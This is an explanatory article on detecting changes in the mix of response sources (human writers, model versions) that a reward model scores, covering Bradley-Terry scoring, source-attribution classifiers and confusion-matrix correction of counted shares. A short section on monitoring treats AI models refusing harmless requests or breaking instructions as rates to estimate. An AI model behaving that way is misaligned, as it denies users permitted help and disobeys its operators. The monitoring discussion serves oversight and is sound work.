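# Detecting shifting mixtures of response sources between reward model training and deployment

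## Reward models, response sources and the label-shift assumption

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Developers of large language models use reward models in place of human judges. They train a reward model on responses that people have already compared, then use it to score responses that no person has looked at. These two sets of responses seldom come from the same mix of sources. The training set may include answers from human writers, several companies' models and older versions of the developer's own model, in proportions that no longer match those in the responses the reward model later scores.

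Label-shift estimation is a family of statistical methods for finding the new proportions without labelling the new responses. The mathematics applies to classes of any kind, such as diseases or authors, but most experiments use images and other standard datasets. Although developers have measured how reward models lose accuracy on new data, no published study appears to have run label-shift estimation on the response sources of a deployed reward model.

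### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are trained on human choices. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such positions can change. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer.

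To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(u, y) for the score of response y to prompt u. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

σ( r(u, y₁) − r(u, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, r is a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced with a layer that outputs one number.

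The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no absolute meaning and a developer can learn little from a falling average. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat models, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that scores compared across prompts often reflected factors such as length and the number of conversation turns, and were a poor guide to which prompts were hard.

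Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular collection of pairs, and warns that a benchmark figure can mislead when the prompts or the current model's outputs differ much from those in the benchmark. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of reward models into picking the best of several candidate answers, filtering machine-generated training data, and supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning. In all three, the responses come from whatever model is in use at the time, so they will often differ from those in the benchmark.

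### Where the responses come from

Some preference datasets contain only responses written by humans. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses two of these, with answers from the forum ExplainLikeImFive and from StackExchange. Other datasets contain only model output, from one model or from many. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the candidates in the first turn of each PRISM conversation come from a pool of 21 models, and the model that wins that turn supplies every candidate in the later turns. Popular models therefore supply a larger share of the candidates in the second turn than in the first, so the mixture of sources shifts within a single dataset. A similar dataset, COMMUNITY, uses one Llama model throughout.

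In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons, each between responses from two different models. They used 17 models that were popular in August 2024. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, about half of them from HelpSteer3. For some of the rest, the developers generated pairs with DeepSeek-V3 and its later, stronger version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, and deliberately took the good responses from the weaker version and the bad ones from the stronger. One way they got bad responses was to give the stronger version a slightly off-topic prompt. Such a response is hardly typical of DeepSeek-V3-0324, so a model's name can be too coarse a label for a source, and the label may also have to include how the model was prompted.

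Developers who regularly retrain their models add a new response source with each round. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of comparisons in which the two responses in each pair came from two variants of the model. Meta drew fresh batches from the latest versions because reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new version's outputs if the reward model has not seen any. Meta also kept older public data, including about a million StackExchange comparisons, and after trying various mixtures gave its own helpfulness data half the weight in training the helpfulness reward model. The training shares were a design choice and had no particular connection to the shares in later use. Nie and colleagues used still more kinds of sources, with responses from a pool of models, from models prompted to rewrite a response, and from annotators who rewrote weak replies by hand.

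Many developers try to train reward models only on the current model's responses. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert explains that different models have different writing patterns, so data from a closely related model is better for training than completions pooled from many popular models. But new human comparisons are expensive, and Lambert notes that many teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

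The source of a response is separate from the source of its label. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained reward models on 155,577 comparisons judged by humans and on the same prompts and responses judged by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The two datasets have the same mixture of response sources even though their labels come from different judges.

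### The mixture and the deployment question

Let x stand for a prompt together with one response, and s for the response source: a human writer, a particular model, or a particular version of a model. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in deployment. Each population is a weighted sum over sources:

p(x) = Σₛ p(s) p(x | s)

q(x) = Σₛ q(s) q(x | s)

The weights p(s) and q(s) are the source proportions, and p(x | s) describes the prompts and responses that go with source s.

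A small invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose that both responses in every pair come from the same source, and that a reward model has these accuracies:

| Source | Accuracy | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Model A | 72% | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Overall accuracy on the training mixture is 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 72 + 0.2 × 60 = 71.1%. On the deployment mixture it is 0.2 × 75 + 0.3 × 72 + 0.5 × 60 = 66.6%. The reward model has lost four and a half points although it ranks each source's responses exactly as well as before. Thirty percent of the traffic has moved from a source it handles well to one it handles badly. (If pairs mix sources, as in HelpSteer3, the same sum runs over kinds of pair, and 17 models make 136 of them.)

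Losses measured on production reward models can be much larger. Nie and colleagues tested each of their reward models on the next batch of data before training on it. The model trained on data up to 18 November 2024 was right on 72.5% of one type of comparison from its own latest batch, but on 61.9% from the 29 December batch. Its successor, whose training data included the December batch, was right on 74.2% of the December comparisons. The two earlier reward models lost more at the same step, about 15 and 16 points. These losses don't measure the effect of a change in proportions alone, because the users' prompts and the models also changed between batches. The accuracies can't be used to work out how much of the loss came from each change.

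The closest formal treatment in the alignment literature concerns the training data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, define a *mixture response shift* as a situation in which, for any prompt u, the training responses follow

P(y | u) = α Q₀(y | u) + β₁ Q₁(y | u) + … + βₙ₋₁ Qₙ₋₁(y | u),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Q₀ is the target distribution, for instance responses that humans prefer, and the other Q's are distributions the developer would rather not imitate too closely, such as synthetic responses from language models. The shift is the gap between this mixture and pure Q₀, which Zhu and colleagues try to close by reweighting the training examples. In terms of the sums above, they want a deployment mixture with all its weight on one source, and they know this in advance.

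A deployed reward model scores a mixture of responses from different sources, and the developer needs to find the proportions. The developer knows the sources of the old responses but may not know those of the new ones. A company that scores only its own models' outputs and records which version produced each one can count the responses from each version. Estimation is needed when no such record exists, such as when outsiders download the reward model and run it on their own data, when it filters text from the open web, or when users have pasted or edited the responses.

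### Why some assumption is necessary

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) analyse the setting of labelled old data and unlabelled new data in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Their example is a pneumonia detector, trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, which suddenly flags 5% of a week's X-rays. They point out that finding the new rate of disease is impossible without assumptions about how the data changed.

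With response sources, this happens because they could all write alike in deployment, so that q(x | s) = q(x) for every source s. The weighted sum then equals q(x) whatever the weights are, so any proposed proportions, such as 90% human, fit the new responses perfectly. More data does not help, because the unlabelled responses reveal only q(x).

Suppose that 10% of human responses and 60% of model B's responses in the training data contained a bulleted list, and that 45% of new responses contain one. If both sources still use lists at the same rates, model B now produces 70% of the responses, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45. But if an update has raised model B's rate to 80%, its share is 50%, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 45. We can't tell which case is true from the overall rate of lists, because it is 45% in both.

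The label-shift assumption settles the matter by ruling out the second one. It requires that

q(x | s) = p(x | s) for every source s,

so that only the weights may change. Lipton and colleagues add two further conditions. Every source present in deployment must also occur in the labelled data, and there must be a classifier whose pattern of predictions for one source is not just a blend of its patterns for the others. Under these three conditions they prove that an estimate of the proportions converges to the truth as the samples grow.

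The first condition requires more than frozen models. Since x includes the prompt, p(x | s) is the probability that source s receives that prompt times the probability that it gives that response to it. The invariance therefore fails if model B is unchanged but now gets most of the coding questions.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Label shift is one of three standard ways in which training data and new data can differ. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) classify the three by what changes and what stays fixed. They call label shift "prior probability shift" and list half a dozen other names for it. Here, c is the class of interest, which need not be the response source.

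| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example from reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The class shares, p(c) | The examples within each class, p(x given c) | Traffic moves from human writers to model B; each source's prompts and responses look as before |
| Covariate shift | The examples, p(x) | The class of a given example, p(c given x) | Users ask harder questions; people would judge any given response as before |
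| Concept shift | Both p(c given x) and p(x given c) | Neither conditional distribution | New guidelines change which responses annotators count as good |

In the covariate-shift row, the class is a verdict of good or bad, and the standard for that verdict stays the same when the questions change. A reward model can still lose accuracy because it learned the standard from different questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that many reward models degrade when the subject or difficulty of the questions shifts.

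Nie and colleagues report a mild case of concept shift. Two of their versions began to use far more emojis, engagement with the second suffered, and the team adjusted both its annotation guidelines and its data. A reply full of emojis that would have won a comparison under the old guidelines might lose under the new ones. The team otherwise kept the guidelines as constant as it could, and credits this for old and new batches still working together in training.

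The kind of shift depends on which variable is treated as the class. In the invented example of the three sources, the change is label shift if the class is the source. If the class is the verdict, the same change is covariate shift, because the mix of texts has changed but people's judgement of any given text has not. Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work on causality, connect label shift with problems in which the class causes the data, as a disease causes symptoms. This fits sources well, because a model produces its response. A verdict comes after the text, so covariate shift is the more natural starting point for verdicts.

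A change in the mixture of sources can change which source most likely wrote a given response, even if each source writes as before. Suppose a response is twice as probable from a human writer as from model B. If humans wrote 50% of the training responses and model B wrote 20%, the odds are five to one that a human wrote it rather than model B. If those shares are reversed in deployment, the odds become five to four in favour of model B. A classifier trained on the old mixture will still give odds of five to one in favour of the human.

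### When the class is a behaviour

The same algebra applies if c is a behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request or breaking a rule, rather than an author. The quantity of interest is then the behaviour's prevalence, the share of responses that show it. Estimating prevalence in unlabelled data is its own research field, called quantification.

Anyone who monitors a deployed model is in this position. Nie and colleagues tracked a dozen such rates from version to version, often using a language model as the judge. The share of responses that the judge flagged as violating a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. Such figures include the judge's mistakes. A judge that caught every real violation but also flagged 5% of the clean responses would report 5.8% when the true rate was below 1%.

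For a monitor, the label-shift assumption means that violations look the same as before and only their frequency has changed. This assumption is less natural for violations than for response sources, because a new model version can break the same rule in different ways. The violations in deployment then no longer resemble those in the labelled data.

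## Classifiers that identify the source of a response

Estimating the source proportions requires measuring something in each response that varies by source. A source classifier, a model trained to predict which source produced a response, uses far more of the text than a crude measure such as the rate of bulleted lists. Such classifiers separate different companies' models almost perfectly but distinguish poorly between two versions of the same company's model.

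### Building the classifier

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual method of sending the same prompts to every model and labelling each response with the model that wrote it. The shared prompts matter because if only one model had answered coding questions, a classifier could do well just by recognizing code, and it would fail once another model started answering those questions too.

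Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses per model, trained on 10,000 of them and held back 1,000. They started from LLM2vec, a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. They averaged these numbers over the response's first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and added a final layer that gives a score to each candidate source. They then trained this layer and a small number of extra parameters inside the embedding model.

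The held-out responses are used to estimate the confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier mistakes each source for each of the others. With 1,000 held-out responses from a source, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for an error rate of 3% and about 1.5 points for an error rate of 40%.

### Which sources are easy to separate

Sun and colleagues ran this test on many groups of models. Some of their results were:

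| Sources to separate | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Small chat models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral) | 96.3% | 25% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and with 72 billion parameters | 85.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and with 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 50% |
| One Llama model under two sampling methods | 50.0% to 59.6% | 50% |
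| One model at five temperatures | 37.9% | 20% |

The last two rows concern sampling settings, which control how a model picks each next token. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The classifier could barely tell the settings apart, but a later test suggests that a change of temperature in deployment could still make a classifier less accurate at identifying the source. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, retrained the same kind of classifier on news articles by seven small open models. Its accuracy fell from 89.9% to 70.2% when those models wrote at higher temperatures.

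Much of what makes a model recognizable comes from its training data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, a classifier separated the copies with 98.9% accuracy. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even with identical data, a different random starting point or data order leaves recognizable traces, though they fade as training goes on.

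### Edited and reformatted responses

Classifiers can identify the source mostly from word choice. Sun and colleagues still got 88.9% accuracy on the five chat models after removing punctuation and formatting and shuffling the words. When they kept only the formatting and replaced every word with a placeholder, accuracy was 73.1%. Adding length or format instructions to the prompt made little difference. For the four small chat models, accuracy was 93.0% with an instruction to use at most 100 words and 91.4% with an instruction to use plain text.

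Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the five chat models' responses. Classifiers trained on the rewritten text identified the source with 91.4% accuracy for paraphrases, 91.8% for Chinese translations and 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. Traces of the source therefore survive rewriting, but these results don't show whether a classifier trained only on the original responses could detect them. Ko and colleagues came closer to testing this by training on articles written by the seven models and testing on human texts that the models had revised or continued. Sun and colleagues' method identified the correct model for 28.6% of these texts, compared with about 14% for guessing.

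### When the prompts change

Users' prompts in deployment will differ from those used to build the classifier. To see how much this matters, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on the four small chat models' responses to one set of prompts and tested them on responses to another. The prompts came from UltraChat, which consists mostly of synthetic dialogues; Cosmopedia, which was designed for generating synthetic data; and LmsysChat and WildChat, which contain real users' conversations.

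| Tested on | Trained on the same prompts | Trained on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LmsysChat | 91.8% | 90.2% (WildChat), 89.9% (UltraChat), 88.3% (Cosmopedia) |
| WildChat | 95.7% | 94.9% (Cosmopedia), 92.4% (UltraChat), 92.0% (LmsysChat) |
| UltraChat | 96.3% | 95.7% (Cosmopedia), 95.1% (WildChat), 94.7% (LmsysChat) |
| Cosmopedia | 99.8% | 99.1% (WildChat), 98.9% (UltraChat), 97.2% (LmsysChat) |

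The classifier trained on UltraChat scores 96.3% on UltraChat and 89.9% on LmsysChat. A classifier trained on LmsysChat itself scores only 91.8% there, so most of the drop occurs because LmsysChat responses are harder to attribute. Training on prompts from a different dataset accounts for about two points of the drop, and for less than four points anywhere in the table.

This is encouraging for labeling individual responses but less so for estimating proportions, because those estimates depend on knowing the error rate. A correction for LmsysChat that used the error rate measured on UltraChat would be biased, because the rate was 3.7% on UltraChat and 10.1% on LmsysChat.

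The source of a response is much harder to identify on some tasks. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simpler classifiers to distinguish eight models, each from a different family. They trained on three sets of prompts and tested on a fourth, and accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 84.2% depending on which set they left out. Within one of these sets, accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice but only 35.9% for rewriting tasks, where chance was 12.5%. A model has less freedom to choose its own words when the user supplies the text. If users began to send more rewriting tasks, the classifier would therefore make more mistakes even if none of the models had changed.

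### Newer models and new versions

Ko and colleagues also tested more recent models. They collected about 30,000 training texts from each of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Mistral model and a Llama model, all in plain prose of 90 to 220 words. The classifier had to identify the model's family, so labeling a GPT-5.2 text "GPT" counted as correct. They compared Sun and colleagues' method with their own, ATLAS, which trains a separate language model on each family's texts and assigns a new text to the family whose language model gives it the highest probability. ATLAS therefore relies on an estimate of p(x | s), the distribution of texts from each source.

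| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, same kinds of text | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new kinds of text and a new system prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Later versions, same kinds of text | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Later versions, new kinds of text and a new system prompt | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Classifiers lose far more accuracy on text from new model versions than on new kinds of text. Sun and colleagues' method assigned more than a quarter of the texts from later versions to the wrong model family.

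The strongest current models can attribute text without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked such models who wrote each of a set of texts by 34 models from 11 companies, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It named the exact model for only 10.7% of all texts, and for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. This doesn't prove that the new versions write alike, because Fable 5.2 had no labelled examples of them to learn from.

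Closely related models are also hard to tell apart when the classifier has labelled examples. Modarres and colleagues separated Llama 3.1 70B from its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, with 66.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They used a simple linear classifier and fewer than 800 responses per model, so a stronger classifier trained on more responses would probably do better. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) similarly reports 80.4% accuracy in identifying a model's family but 49.6% in identifying the individual model.

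Someone who can send requests to the model has a better option. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that asks a model for a sequence of integers and identifies the model from its answer. The method correctly identified the source of 701 of 756 answers from 51 models, but it mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash 57% of the time. Pooling five answers raised that error rate to 78%. A monitor that only receives finished responses can't use this method because it can't request the integers.

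An ordinary classifier must assign every response to a source it knows, so it mislabels responses from any source missing from its list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of training, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues found a similar problem with detectors that had no fixed list of sources. The three best attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. If these detectors were used to count sources, new responses from Kimi K3 would appear as an increase in Claude's share.

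### Separating human writing from model output

Some responses may come from human writers, and the best detectors now distinguish human from AI writing very accurately on ordinary documents. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and several general-purpose models on essays, news, fiction and other texts. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

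Human text that a model has rewritten or polished is harder to classify. On a smaller sample, Gemini judged the prose correctly for 96.5% of fully AI-generated texts and 78.6% of these rewritten or polished texts. *Beyond Via* (2026) applies Sun and colleagues' code to academic abstracts, with people as one of seven classes, and its classifier fairly often mistakes human text for a model's.

These detectors can also fail on new model versions. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors to separate the rewrites from the originals, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on the same version that produced the rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only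 on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that could be tested this way, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A monitor using such a detector could therefore show a false jump in the human share on the day a new model came out.

### How finely to divide the sources

A deployment often moves from one version of a model to the next, as with the Meta chat models that Nie and colleagues describe. Classifiers measure this kind of change worst. Suppose the new version's share of responses rises from 50% to 90%, and the classifier is right 63.1% of the time on each version, as for the hardest Qwen pair. The share it assigns to the new version rises only from 50% to about 60%. With the 99.3% accuracy that Sun and colleagues found for ChatGPT and Claude, the assigned share would rise to 89%. A correction can recover the true share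 in both cases, but with the weaker classifier it makes the random error several times larger.

Keeping a company's versions as separate classes is usually better, even though the estimate is noisier, unless their responses are so similar that the distinction hardly matters. Merging them into one class would make the classifier's measured accuracy look excellent, but when traffic moves from the old version to the new one, the responses within the merged class change, and the label-shift assumption fails for that class. The fall from 99.6% to 72.0% in Ko and colleagues' test shows how large the effect can be. Merging also hides any difference in how well the reward model scores the two versions.

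To keep model versions separate, a classifier has to be retrained with labelled responses from each new version as well as the old ones. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A single detector trained on all 23 versions did well on most but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained only on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding new models by keeping summary statistics for each class and updating the classifier from them. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods on both old and new models.

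Comparing word frequencies can help a developer predict whether a new version needs this work. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the vocabulary of every pair of versions and found that the more two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had the vocabularies that differed most from any predecessor's. The comparison needs only a sample of the new version's text, so a developer can make it before that version goes into use.

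## Estimating source proportions by inverting a confusion matrix

A developer with a source classifier can run it on the deployment responses and report the share it assigns to each source. This estimate, called classify and count, is usually wrong because the mistakes that add responses to a source's count seldom balance the mistakes that remove them. The developer can correct the estimate using the classifier's confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues call their version of this correction Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). It uses only the classifier's predictions, and it works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the pattern of mistakes stays the same in deployment.

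### From error rates to true shares

Write ŝ for the source that the classifier names. The share of deployment responses that it assigns to source i is a sum over the true sources j:

q(ŝ = i) = Σⱼ q(ŝ = i | s = j) q(s = j)

This equation holds for any classifier and any data. The developer can find the left side by counting, but knows neither factor on the right because the deployment responses have no labels.

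The invariance assumption supplies the first factor. The classifier is a fixed function of x, the prompt and response, so the source can affect its answer only through x. If source j's prompts and responses have the same distribution in deployment as in training, the classifier will name source i for the same fraction of them:

q(ŝ = i | s = j) = p(ŝ = i | s = j)

The developer can measure the rate on the right using labelled responses. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it was trained on, so Lipton and colleagues train it on half of the labelled data and measure its error rates on the other half. They suggest a developer could instead use all the data for both steps, which would introduce a small bias.

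Let M be the confusion matrix, in which column j lists the fractions of source j's responses that the classifier assigns to each source. Let c be the list of counted shares and q the list of true shares. Then

c = M q, and therefore q = M⁻¹ c,

where M⁻¹ is the inverse of M, the matrix that undoes multiplication by M. With k sources, this means solving k linear equations in k unknowns.

Of the three conditions for label-shift estimation, invariance allows the developer to use the old error rates in place of the new ones. The second, that every deployment source also occurs in the labelled data, ensures that M has a column for each source. The third is that M has an inverse, which means that no two different mixtures produce the same counted shares. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the true weights are the only solution under this condition,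 and that without it some cases have more than one solution.

The derivation requires slightly less than the full invariance assumption. Ziegler and Czyż (2023) point out in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* that only the distribution of the classifier's answers for each source has to stay the same. A model could start using more emojis without invalidating the estimate, as long as the classifier still makes the same mistakes on its responses at the same rates.

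Lipton and colleagues write the system in terms of importance weights, w(s) = q(s) / p(s), where q(s) is the deployment share of source s and p(s) is its training share. If J is the matrix M with each column multiplied by that source's training share, then c = J w and w = J⁻¹ c. Multiplying each weight w(s) by p(s) gives the deployment share q(s).

### A worked example with three sources

Suppose, as in the earlier accuracy example, that human writers supplied 50% of the training responses, model A 30% and model B 20%, and that the true deployment shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The source classifier has this confusion matrix:

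| Classifier's answer | Human responses | Model A's responses | Model B's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 4% | 2% |
| Model A | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| Model B | 5% | 16% | 80% |

With a very large sample, the counted shares would be:

H: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.202

Model A: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.340

Model B: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.458

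The count for humans is nearly right only because the mistakes happen to cancel. Model B loses 10 points to the other two sources and gains only 5.8 from them, so its count is 4.2 points too low.

The developer sees only the three totals on the right. Let h, a and b be the unknown shares. Since they add up to 1, we can replace b with 1 − h − a in the first two equations, which gives

0.88h + 0.02a = 0.182

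−0.13h + 0.62a = 0.160

The solution is h = 0.20 and a = 0.30, which leaves b = 0.50. These are the true shares, and dividing them by the training shares gives importance weights of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.5. The inversion would have failed if an update had changed model B's column.

Sampling adds random error, and the inversion makes it larger. With 1,000 deployment responses and an exactly known matrix, the corrected shares have standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points for humans, 2.3 for model A and 2.4 for model B. The raw share for model B has a smaller standard error, 1.6 points, but it is centred on 45.8% no matter how many responses are collected.

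Ziegler and Czyż found the same difference in a simulation with five classes and a classifier that was right 85% of the time. The first class had a true share of 70%. At those rates, classify and count settles at about 61% for that class. As they increased the unlabelled sample from 10 items to 10,000, the corrected estimates approached the truth and the raw count did not.

### The same correction in epidemiology

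Lipton and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published the same estimator in 1966. A screening test for a disease is a classifier with two classes, and some of its positive results are false. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) warns that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common the disease is, and gives the adjustment needed. With two classes the matrix inversion reduces to one line:

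true share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

*Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) introduced this formula to quantification research, where it is known as adjusted count. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and showed that the method suits data such as images, because the classifier reduces each image to a single predicted label before estimation.

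The formula becomes unstable when the two rates in the denominator are close. Forman later proposed trying many thresholds for a positive result and taking the median of the estimates. According to *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019), this procedure keeps only thresholds at which the denominator exceeds 25%. A classifier separates the hardest pair of Qwen models with 63.1% accuracy. If its errors are symmetric, the denominator is 63.1 − 36.9 = 26.2%, barely above the cutoff.

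*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) uses adjusted count to estimate the share of summaries submitted by paid online workers that a language model generated. A classifier labels each summary as human-written or generated, and the paper corrects the share flagged as generated using the classifier's false positive and false negative rates. The study estimates the proportions of two sources but does not involve a reward model.

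### Why similar sources need more data

Consider two sources that each produce half of the deployment responses, and a classifier that is right equally often on both. If its accuracy is α, the corrected share is

(counted share − (1 − α)) / (2α − 1)

With 1,000 responses, the counted share has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points. The correction divides that error by 2α − 1, which is close to 1 for an excellent classifier and 0 for one that performs at chance.

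| Classifier accuracy | Divisor | Standard error of the corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% (ChatGPT and Claude) | 0.986 | 1.6 points |
| 77% | 0.54 | 2.9 points |
| 63.1% (the hardest Qwen pair) | 0.262 | 6.0 points |

These figures include only the random error from sampling deployment responses and treat the classifier's error rates as known. A developer would need about 14,000 responses to reduce the standard error for the Qwen pair to 1.6 points. This is feasible for a widely used model, since the deployment responses need no labels.

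Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let n be the number of labelled responses used to measure the error rates, m the number of deployment responses and k the number of sources. Their bound on the error in the importance weights is

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C / σ²) × ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m )

The left side is the squared error of each estimated weight, summed over the sources. In the bracket on the right, the first term comes from measuring the confusion matrix on a limited labelled sample, and the second from counting a limited number of deployment responses. Each term shrinks as its own sample grows, so collecting more deployment responses won't make up for a small labelled sample.

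‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It equals 3 for three sources whose shares haven't changed, and 7.41 in the worked example. A large shift makes the estimate harder because a source with a weight of 2.5 magnifies any error in its column of J by 2.5. k is the number of shares to estimate, and C is a constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰ if n > 80 log n / σ².

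The remaining quantity, σ, is the smallest singular value of J. (The theorem uses the word "eigenvalue", but the proofs use the singular value.) Changes in the weights move the counted shares, and σ is the size of the smallest movement that a change of length 1 can produce. If two sources look identical to the classifier, shifting traffic from one to the other leaves the counts unchanged, so σ is zero and the bound is infinite.

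In the two-source example with equal training shares, σ is the accuracy minus one half, which gives 0.493, 0.27 and 0.131 for the three rows of the table. The error bound and the standard errors in the table are proportional to 1/σ, and the number of responses needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/σ².

With a perfect classifier, σ equals the smallest training share, so a source with few labelled examples makes the bound worse even though the classifier makes no errors. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend labelling equal numbers of examples from each class when there is a choice. Sun and colleagues' held-out set is balanced in this way.

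The bound shows which factors matter but is much too loose to predict the error. The proof sets C to 80. For the 99.3% classifier and 1,000 deployment responses, the second term alone then allows a squared error of about 4.5, or an error of about 2.1 in weights that both equal 1. The actual standard error of each weight is about 0.03.

A second inequality bounds the error in the shares themselves. Its main term multiplies the squared error in the weights by the square of the largest training share, and a smaller term accounts for error in measuring the training shares.

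Lipton and colleagues also suggest using σ to choose between classifiers, since a developer can estimate it from labelled data alone. The resulting ranking can be very different from one based on accuracy. In a three-class example from Ziegler and Czyż, the classifier identifies the first class 96% of the time but can barely separate the other two, getting each right 50% of the time and mistaking it for the other 48% of the time. Its average accuracy is 65.3%. A classifier with the same accuracy but evenly spread mistakes would have a σ 24 times as large and would be far better for estimating all three shares.

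### Soft predictions

A classifier usually gives a probability for each source before predicting the most likely one. In the soft version of BBSE, the developer averages these probabilities over the deployment responses instead of counting how often each source is predicted. Column j of the confusion matrix then holds the average probabilities that the classifier gives to each source on held-out responses from source j. The derivation doesn't change, because the probabilities also depend only on x. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, since any consistent bias affects the matrix and the deployment average alike.

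The soft method helps with rare sources. If model B wrote only 1% of the training responses, a classifier may never predict it. Model B's row in the ordinary matrix will then contain only zeros, so the matrix has no inverse. But the classifier may still assign model B an average probability of 4% on responses model B wrote and 1% on all others, and the soft method can use that difference.

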